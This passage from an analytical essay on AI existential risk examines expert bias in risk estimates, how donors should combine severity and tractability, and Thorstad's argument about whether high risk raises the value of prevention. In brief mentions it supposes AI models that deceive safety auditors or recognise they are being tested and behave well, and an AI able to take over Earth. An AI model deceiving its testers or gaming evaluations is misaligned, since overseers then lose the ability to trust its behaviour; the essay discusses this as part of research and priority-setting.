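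It also matters whether people formed their beliefs before or after choosing their work. Someone who compared several fields and chose AI safety because it looked both important and tractable will naturally still think so afterwards. It is more suspicious when someone's beliefs change but their plans don't. For example, an engineer at an AI company might become convinced that AI could kill everyone, then conclude that the best response is to stay in the same job, now for the sake of safety. By this test, Coxon, who resigned before his shares vested, looks less biased than colleagues who found a new reason to stay. Those colleagues may still be right, since a biased person can reach a true conclusion.

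### Why accusations of bias settle so little

Either side can make these accusations. A critic can say that safety researchers exaggerate the danger because their jobs depend on it, and a researcher can reply that AI companies play it down to protect their profits. The critic's argument would also apply to people who study climate change or nuclear war. Money is also a weak motive for safety researchers whose skills are in demand elsewhere.

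Friendship and status may be stronger motives. In the persuasion tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may have picked up their worries from friends, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to attend.

The patterns that bias predicts are weak evidence of it, because they can also arise without bias. A halo effect around AI would produce a negative correlation between severity and tractability, but so would the part-whole link, the success curve and selection into the field. If safety staff believe what suits their jobs, they should rate both severity and tractability higher than outsiders do, but the same would be true if people joined the field because they already held those beliefs. Suppose a negative correlation would appear in 80% of surveys of a biased field and 70% of surveys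 of an unbiased one. A reader who initially put the probability of bias at 50% should raise it only to 53% after seeing a negative correlation.

### How the predictions compare with the surveys

| Prediction | Nearest evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff think the risk is higher than developers' staff do | Field found a two-point gap on a five-point scale | Yes, but selection predicts it too |
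| Safety staff have the most faith in safety work | In Field's survey, they fell between industry and academics on whether it wastes time | Not supported, but only about seven safety researchers answered |
| Developers' staff avoid saying that the risk is high and unsolved | Hubinger says both in public | Not for everyone, and no survey gives the correlation within this group |
| People who dislike AI think it more dangerous and harder to make safe | Forecasters who worry more about AI also worry more about nuclear weapons and biological risks | Only in part, since dislike of AI can't explain the other worries |
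| People who see no solution play down the danger | Five of Bensinger's 13 most worried respondents thought research could remove 40% of the risk or less | Not for these five, though people in denial probably wouldn't join the field |

Only the first prediction clearly holds, and it doesn't concern tractability. The Canadian toxicologists showed a similar pattern of worry about several dangers at once, with a correlation of 0.32 between their ratings of nuclear power and street drugs. That correlation fits the general outlook suggested by the persuasion tournament better than feelings about one technology.

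Two other results count slightly against the idea that safety specialists believe whatever makes their work look worthwhile. If they exaggerated both the severity of the risk and the tractability of alignment, that would push the correlation upwards, but it was weakly negative in Bensinger's small sample. The leaders at the 2026 summit also ranked technical safety research low for extra resources, which they wouldn't have done out of loyalty to it, though many of them may work on policy instead.

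The most convincing evidence of motivated reasoning in AI comes from what people say about themselves. Bengio used to reassure himself that the risks were remote and that others would fix them. Either belief would have excused him from acting. But he later came to see the danger as severe and without a solution in sight, which is the least comfortable combination of views in the table of motives. Comfort may help explain why he took so long to change his mind, but it doesn't explain the views he came to hold.

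### Studies that could separate the explanations

The most useful study would ask applicants for safety jobs about severity and tractability before any offers went out, and again a year later. It would compare the people who got a job with those who narrowly missed one. Both groups chose to apply, so selection couldn't explain a larger change in the beliefs of those who got a job. If estimates of the risk typically shifted by about 15 percentage points over the year and getting the job added another five, the study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. New staff might also change their beliefs because of what they learn at work, so it would help to compare people who do similar research at a developer and at a non-profit.

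To test for solution aversion, researchers could give all the experts the same summary of the danger, but tell half of them that the main proposal is more money for alignment research and the other half that it is an international halt. They should ask about the risk if nobody adopts the proposal, because a promising remedy is a legitimate reason to lower an estimate of the overall risk. If developers' staff who read about a halt gave lower estimates than those who read about funding, they would probably be reacting to the remedy. A drastic proposal might also make readers think the danger must be serious, which would hide some of the effect, but academics would make the same inference and could serve as a comparison.

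Testing for a halo effect requires a different design. Half of the experts could rate severity and tractability in one sitting, and the other half could rate them several weeks apart. If the correlation is weaker in the second group, part of it probably came from answering both questions in the same mood or trying to sound consistent. A lasting dislike of AI would still affect both ratings after the delay, so a third group could answer with only a few seconds per question, as the students in Finucane's study did. Time pressure should strengthen the correlation if it comes from feelings and weaken it if it depends on working through the logic.

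The toxicologists suggest one more experiment. Half of the experts could read about a safety audit in which an AI model behaves well, and the other half about the same audit with a model that deceives its testers. Both groups would then say how well such audits predict the behaviour of more capable models. If developers' staff trusted the audit more when the model behaved well, and safety staff trusted it more when the model lied, the difference would be hard to explain by who chose which job. It wouldn't prove motivated reasoning, since people with good evidence for their views are right to be wary of a result that contradicts them. Asking everyone how much they trust the method before they see the result would at least show who changed their standards afterwards.

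## How to set priorities when the two estimates depend on each other

Whatever explains the link between severity and tractability, a donor deciding what to fund still has to combine the two estimates. People who compare causes usually multiply them, using a framework with three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. It began at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, developed it further. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors so that their units cancel:

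- Importance is the good that people would do by solving a given share of the problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one more person or dollar represents.

80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* says, "Roughly speaking, the three factors multiply together." The product of importance, tractability and neglectedness is the good that one more person or dollar does. The detailed version uses logarithmic scores, in which two extra points mean ten times as much, so people can add the scores instead of multiplying. For example, a problem scores 16 for importance if solving it would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, 4 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it, and 8 for neglectedness if 100 people work on it full time. The total of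 28 means one more person lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is 10 × 1% ÷ 100.

80,000 Hours warns that careless scoring can count the same advantage twice. A different error arises when importance and tractability are both uncertain. Its framework gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. That is reasonable if the problem is equally serious whether it proves easy or hard to solve, but alignment may be easiest to solve in the cases where it matters least.

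### What multiplying averages leaves out

The forum writer finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, illustrates the error with two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but you have less than a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. Someone flips a coin and puts one of them in a box. The average prize is about $500 and your average chance of success is about a half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. In fact it is worth less than $1, because the large prize always comes with the hopeless puzzle. (The post prints the misleading figures about ten times too high, but the point stands.)

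To apply this to AI, let *S* be the risk of catastrophe and *T* the share of it that a stated amount of extra effort would remove. Fixing the amount of effort takes care of neglectedness. The donor wants the average of *S* × *T*, and a standard identity gives it:

E[*ST*] = E[*S*] E[*T*] + Cov(*S*, *T*)

E means an average over all the cases, weighted by their probabilities. The average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the average, over the same cases, of *S* minus its average multiplied by *T* minus its average. If high risk goes with low tractability, the covariance is negative and multiplying the averages gives too high an answer.

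Suppose one expert puts the risk at 2% and thinks a research programme would remove half of it. Another puts the risk at 80% and thinks the programme would remove one hundredth of it. The first expects a reduction of 1 percentage point and the second expects 0.8, so they nearly agree about the programme's benefit, and their average is 0.9. If a survey published only the average risk, 41%, and the average removable share, 25.5%, a reader who multiplied them would get about 10.5 points, more than ten times what either expert believes. That is 9.6 points above the experts' average because the covariance between their two estimates is −9.6 points.

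Such extreme disagreement is unusual, and a weaker correlation causes a smaller error. The covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of *S* and *T*. Suppose the average risk is 40% with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average removable share is 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation is −0.3. Multiplying the averages gives 12 points, while the correct figure is 10.5. O'Brien and colleagues also multiplied averages to rank research areas, and even in their most disputed area the covariance could have changed the result by at most about a fifth.

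Logarithmic scores avoid this error but introduce another. Because the scores add, averaging each expert's total gives the same answer as averaging importance and tractability separately and then adding them. For the two experts above, converting the average score back gives 0.89 points, which is almost exactly right. But averaging logarithms produces a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever the products differ. If even one expert thinks research can achieve nothing, the geometric mean is zero, however hopeful the others are.

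### One person, three possible worlds

The same problem arises within one person's beliefs. Suppose a donor considers three scenarios equally likely and asks what a research programme would do in each.

| World | Risk | Share the programme removes | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 5% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Alignment is hard | 30% | 20% | 6.0 |
| Alignment is nearly impossible | 90% | 1% | 0.9 |
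| Average | 41.7% | 20.3% | 3.0 |

The programme lowers the risk by 3.0 points on average, but multiplying the average risk by the average share removed gives 8.5. The world where alignment is nearly impossible accounts for 72% of the total risk but only 10% of the benefit. Two thirds of the benefit comes from the middle world, where the risk is substantial and research can still reduce it.

The rule is therefore to multiply within each world, or within each expert's answers, before averaging. A donor who prefers two summary figures can instead multiply the total risk by the share of that *total* the programme removes. That share is 7.1%, because the dangerous worlds get more weight, and 7.1% of 41.7% is 3.0 percentage points.

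Multiplying averages can also make a programme look worse than it is. In the earlier example where experts disagreed only about how much alignment work people would do, an extra researcher-year helped most where the risk was highest. If a donor treats those three views as equally likely to be right, the extra year reduces the risk by 0.40 points on average, but multiplying the averages gives 0.28.

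### When experts can stand in for worlds

Few donors can construct their own worlds from scratch. They can instead treat each expert's view as a possible world if the experts disagree because they have different theories of how AI will develop, one of those theories is roughly right, and the donor doesn't know which. The donor should then weight each expert by the probability that their theory is right. The number of experts who hold a theory is a poor substitute for that probability, since ten people who learned their views from the same colleague provide little more evidence than one.

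Experts are poor stand-ins for different theories if they disagree because of error or vocabulary. Suppose two experts have the same theory, but each misjudges the risk and the removable share by random amounts. Their errors partly cancel in each average, so the donor should average first and then multiply. If one expert counts disempowerment as doom and the other counts only extinction, the donor needs to convert their answers to a common definition before combining them in either order.

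Polarised experts can also overlook the scenario in which research would help most. The two experts in the first example expect benefits of 1 point and 0.8 points. If the donor adds a third, equally likely possibility, that the risk is 30% and the programme would remove a fifth of it, the average benefit rises from 0.9 points to 2.6. A panel made up only of sceptics and pessimists could therefore make research look nearly useless.

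Even on a well-chosen panel, each expert's pair of figures is already an average over the scenarios that expert considers possible, so multiplying the two can mislead. The imaginary expert from the start of this report thought research was equally likely to cut the risk from 20% to 10% or from 90% to 89%. If a survey asked for the average risk and the average share of it that research would remove, this expert would answer 55% and 26%, which multiply to 14 percentage points, but the true average reduction is 5.5 points. The simplest fix is to ask each expert directly how many percentage points the extra effort would remove.

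### Problems of unknown difficulty

finm also advises asking directly when success is all or nothing. People who argue that the world is just short of solving alignment, so one more push would save it, are treating a best guess about the difficulty as certain. Suppose other people will do 100 researcher-years of work before the deadline and a donor can pay for 100 more. The donor's money solves the problem if it takes 150 researcher-years, but achieves nothing if it takes 250.

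If the donor instead thinks the difficulty could be anything from *x* to *y*, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the chance that raising the total effort from *z*₀ to *z*₁ makes the difference is

log(*z*₁/*z*₀) / log(*y*/*x*).

If alignment could take anywhere from 10 to 1,000 researcher-years, doubling the effort from 100 to 200 has a 15% chance of making the difference. If the range is 1 to 10,000, the chance is 7.5%. finm recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that your work probably won't decide the outcome but doing it because the small chance that it will is worth having. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that relying on a best guess can also make people too pessimistic. The donor who settled on 250 researcher-years would have given up, overlooking the possibility that alignment is easier than it looks.

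In the simplest version of Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability is *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the effort so far and *p* is the probability of solving the problem by the time total effort reaches *y*. If there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times its current level, tractability is 0.11. If reaching the same chance would take 10,000 times the current effort, tractability is 0.054. So a donor can misjudge the difficulty by a factor of 100 and the value of the work by only a factor of two.

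The chance that a problem is impossible has a more direct effect, because it lowers *p*. Cotton-Barratt's example of an impossible problem is building a perpetual motion machine, and Yampolskiy compares controllable superintelligence to the same machine. A donor who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Yampolskiy is right should still value alignment research about two-thirds as much as they otherwise would.

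The model has weaknesses when applied to alignment. In most research, extra work brings forward a discovery that someone would have made anyway, and much of Cotton-Barratt's analysis measures the benefit of having it sooner. But alignment has a deadline, because the solution needs to arrive before superintelligence does. In a discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, one reader also asked whether it is realistic to treat technical progress as either complete success or complete failure. It may not be for alignment, since partial solutions could make moderately capable systems safe enough to help solve the rest of the problem.

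### Planning for easy, hard and impossible cases

Some organisations have planned for several levels of alignment difficulty at once. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough to align advanced AI, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a major scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they should not build one.

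In the optimistic scenario, Anthropic planned to help policymakers with the social dangers. In the intermediate one, it would develop and spread safe training methods. In the pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety methods don't work and "sound the alarm". The company expected research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenario, which matches the donor's table above.

Spreading effort in this way is hard to justify if each extra dollar does as much good as the last, because a donor would then do more good by putting everything into the option with the highest average benefit. Spreading makes sense when returns diminish, or when one part of the portfolio produces information that improves the rest.

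In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the plan, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it doesn't discuss incentives. The company's founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from faster progress, and the plan doesn't explain why they would resist that incentive. This matters because the plan depends on building advanced models to study them. Suppose building them also speeds up AI development, and this raises the risk from 90% to 98% in the world where alignment is nearly impossible. The donor's research programme would then reduce the risk by 2 and 6 percentage points in the two better worlds and increase it by 8 in the worst, for an average benefit of zero.

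Anthropic's 2023 document promised public commitments to train more capable models only if the company could meet safety standards, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised that decision in November. Leike's hope of handing the alignment of superintelligence to a trustworthy AI suits the intermediate scenario but would do little in the pessimistic one. Amodei's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is closer to sounding the alarm.

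### Concentrating on worlds where effort matters

Two thirds of the benefit in the donor's table comes from the middle world, so a researcher could reasonably choose projects that would work there and ignore the other two worlds. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* compares this to a losing card player who knows that most draws lead to defeat, but plays so as to win if one of the few good cards turns up.

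Yudkowsky, whose 2022 essay prompted that reply, objects to a habit that looks similar, in which a researcher finds that a scheme works only if some convenient assumption is true, and assumes it because everyone is doomed otherwise. When another obstacle appears, the researcher makes another assumption. After three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, the situation the researcher is planning for has only a 2.7% chance of being real. Yudkowsky adds that when things go unexpectedly well, they rarely do so in the specific way someone was counting on, and that desperate schemes tend to cause harm and take resources from better ones.

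*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* concedes that its card-playing attitude carries this risk. Researchers can avoid it by keeping track of the probabilities. Someone who works on the middle world should still put AI risk at 41.7% when talking to a government, and should still count any harm their project would do in the other two worlds. The middle world is worth concentrating on because it has a one-in-three chance of being real as well as a large benefit. If its probability fell to 3% and the other two worlds shared the rest equally, it would supply only about 11% of the benefit and would no longer justify that focus.

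### Moving from research to policy

If alignment research looks hopeless in the most dangerous worlds, political work may be a better investment. Suppose the donor could instead fund a campaign for an international slowdown, and expects it to remove 8% of the risk in every world.

| World | Points removed by research | Points removed by the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 2.0 | 0.4 |
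| Alignment is hard | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Alignment is nearly impossible | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The campaign is slightly better. A donor who multiplied averages would prefer research by a wide margin, estimating 8.5 points for research and 3.3 for the campaign. Ignoring the dependence between severity and tractability therefore favours whatever works best when the danger is low.

The assumption that politics works equally well in every world is doubtful, though. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, governments would have little reason to act in the world where a slowdown would help most. If the campaign removed only 2% of the risk there, its average benefit would fall to 1.5 points, half that of research. But frightening incidents could make politicians more willing to act in the dangerous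 worlds, which would raise the campaign's value.

An individual's skills matter too. MIRI, which has turned from research towards public communication, says in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that it is relatively new to policy and is probably making mistakes. It accepts that blunt warnings may lead to fewer invitations in the short term because it thinks candour is most likely to succeed. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the typical performer. An excellent alignment researcher who would be a mediocre lobbyist could easily lose more by switching than the difference between 3.0 and 3.3.

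### Paying to find out how hard the problem is

A donor who could learn which world is real would fund research in the first two and the campaign in the third. The average benefit would be (2.0 + 6.0 + 7.2)/3, or 5.1 points, compared with 3.3 from funding the campaign without knowing. If benefits are proportional to spending, it would be worth spending up to a third of the budget to find out. This is a strong argument for research that measures how well alignment methods work, even if that research doesn't itself make any AI system safer.

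No real test would be that good. Anthropic's warning suggests a test that can recognise the middle world but can't distinguish the easy world from the nearly impossible one. If the donor responded to an ambiguous result by funding the campaign, such a test would still be useful. The average benefit would be (0.4 + 6.0 + 7.2)/3, or 4.5 points, because mistakenly campaigning in the easy world loses only 1.6 points. But if the donor took every reassuring result at face value and funded research, the average would be 3.0 points, which is worse than having no test. These figures support Anthropic's advice to assume that the pessimistic scenario is still possible until there is enough evidence against it.

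A model that passes very hard tests might be safe, or it might have detected that it was being tested. Anthropic hoped to tell these cases apart eventually with interpretability, which it thought would make the task "merely very difficult" instead of close to impossible. A donor also needs the answer in time to use it, because a campaign that starts only after researchers have shown that alignment is impossible may have no time to get a treaty signed.

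### Whether pessimism makes the work more valuable

The calculations so far treat every percentage point of risk as equally valuable to remove. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He uses a simple model from Ord to show that the size of the extinction risk need not affect how important prevention is, although people who care about the distant future often assume that a higher risk makes it more important.

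Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value *v*, that humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* in every century, and that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing the risk in later centuries.

1. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which sums to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.
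2. If humanity does survive this century, it gains *v* for this century plus the same prospects again, which comes to *v*/*r*.
3. The project lowers this century's risk from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so it raises the chance of survival by *fr*.
4. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. At a higher risk, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter on average. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If the project removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, a higher risk estimate lowers its value. Removing one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

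Even under more generous assumptions, a higher estimate of risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 50 times as much. If all centuries are instead equally valuable, a project that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every century from now on would still be worth only five ninths of a century.

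The model also assumes that *f* doesn't depend on *r*, whereas the logistic success curve implies that the same effort removes a smaller fraction of a larger risk. Pessimism would therefore reduce the value of the work even further. The donor's priorities would also change if the risks in the three worlds recurred every century. Research would be worth 0.4*v* in the easy world, 0.2*v* in the hard one and 0.01*v* in the nearly impossible one. Two thirds of the benefit would come from the easy world, where surviving this century leads to a longer future.

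The result matters much less to someone who cares only about people alive today, because the benefit within this century is *frv*, which rises with the risk. Gowers' calculation of the lives saved also does not depend on any assumption about later centuries. Thorstad accepts that some work on extinction risk may be worth funding on those grounds, but disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

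### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have learned to manage it, and the risk will fall to a low level if they survive the next few centuries. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, including this one, and let *V* be the value of the safe future that follows. The project is then worth

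*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) *V*.

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period and can't exceed *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, *V* is 999*v*, and a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth has the following value, measured in centuries like the present one.

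| Length of the dangerous period | Risk of 2% per century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 80% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century | 2.0 | 20 | 80 |
| Two centuries | 2.0 | 16 | 16 |
| Five centuries | 1.9 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Ten centuries | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| For ever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger ends with this century, the project's value rises in proportion to the risk. If the danger lasts longer, higher risk raises the value only up to a point. The second term is largest when *r*, the risk per century, is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries the danger lasts. With a five-century period, the project is therefore most valuable at a risk of about 20% per century. At 80%, humanity is almost certain to die out later even if the project succeeds.

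The answer therefore depends on whether the danger will end soon, and *High risk, low reward* finds the usual arguments for this weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but Sagan and Ord say little about how this would happen or why it would lower the risk so much. Another is that people will spend more on safety as they get richer. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, this spending eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists fear new technology, and that it assumes societies will spend the right amount on safety. A third is that settling other planets would protect humanity. That would help against asteroids, but an AI able to take over the Earth could presumably defeat a colony on Mars too.

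These objections show that a quick end to the danger is unproven, but not that it is very unlikely. The donor should average over this uncertainty too. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it never falls. The project is then worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value if the danger is certainly permanent. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point by quoting Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humans will survive for a billion years, or that they won't. A sceptic can answer that most of the value now comes from an unlikely and convenient scenario, so the estimate is only as reliable as the 10% figure.

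Thorstad leaves out one argument about AI, saying it raises too many questions for a single paper. The argument is that a well-controlled superintelligence might manage every later danger. The perilous period would then end once alignment was solved, and the top row of the table would apply. But people might solve alignment for the first superintelligence and still face the same risk each time someone built another. The danger could then last as long as anyone was free to build one.
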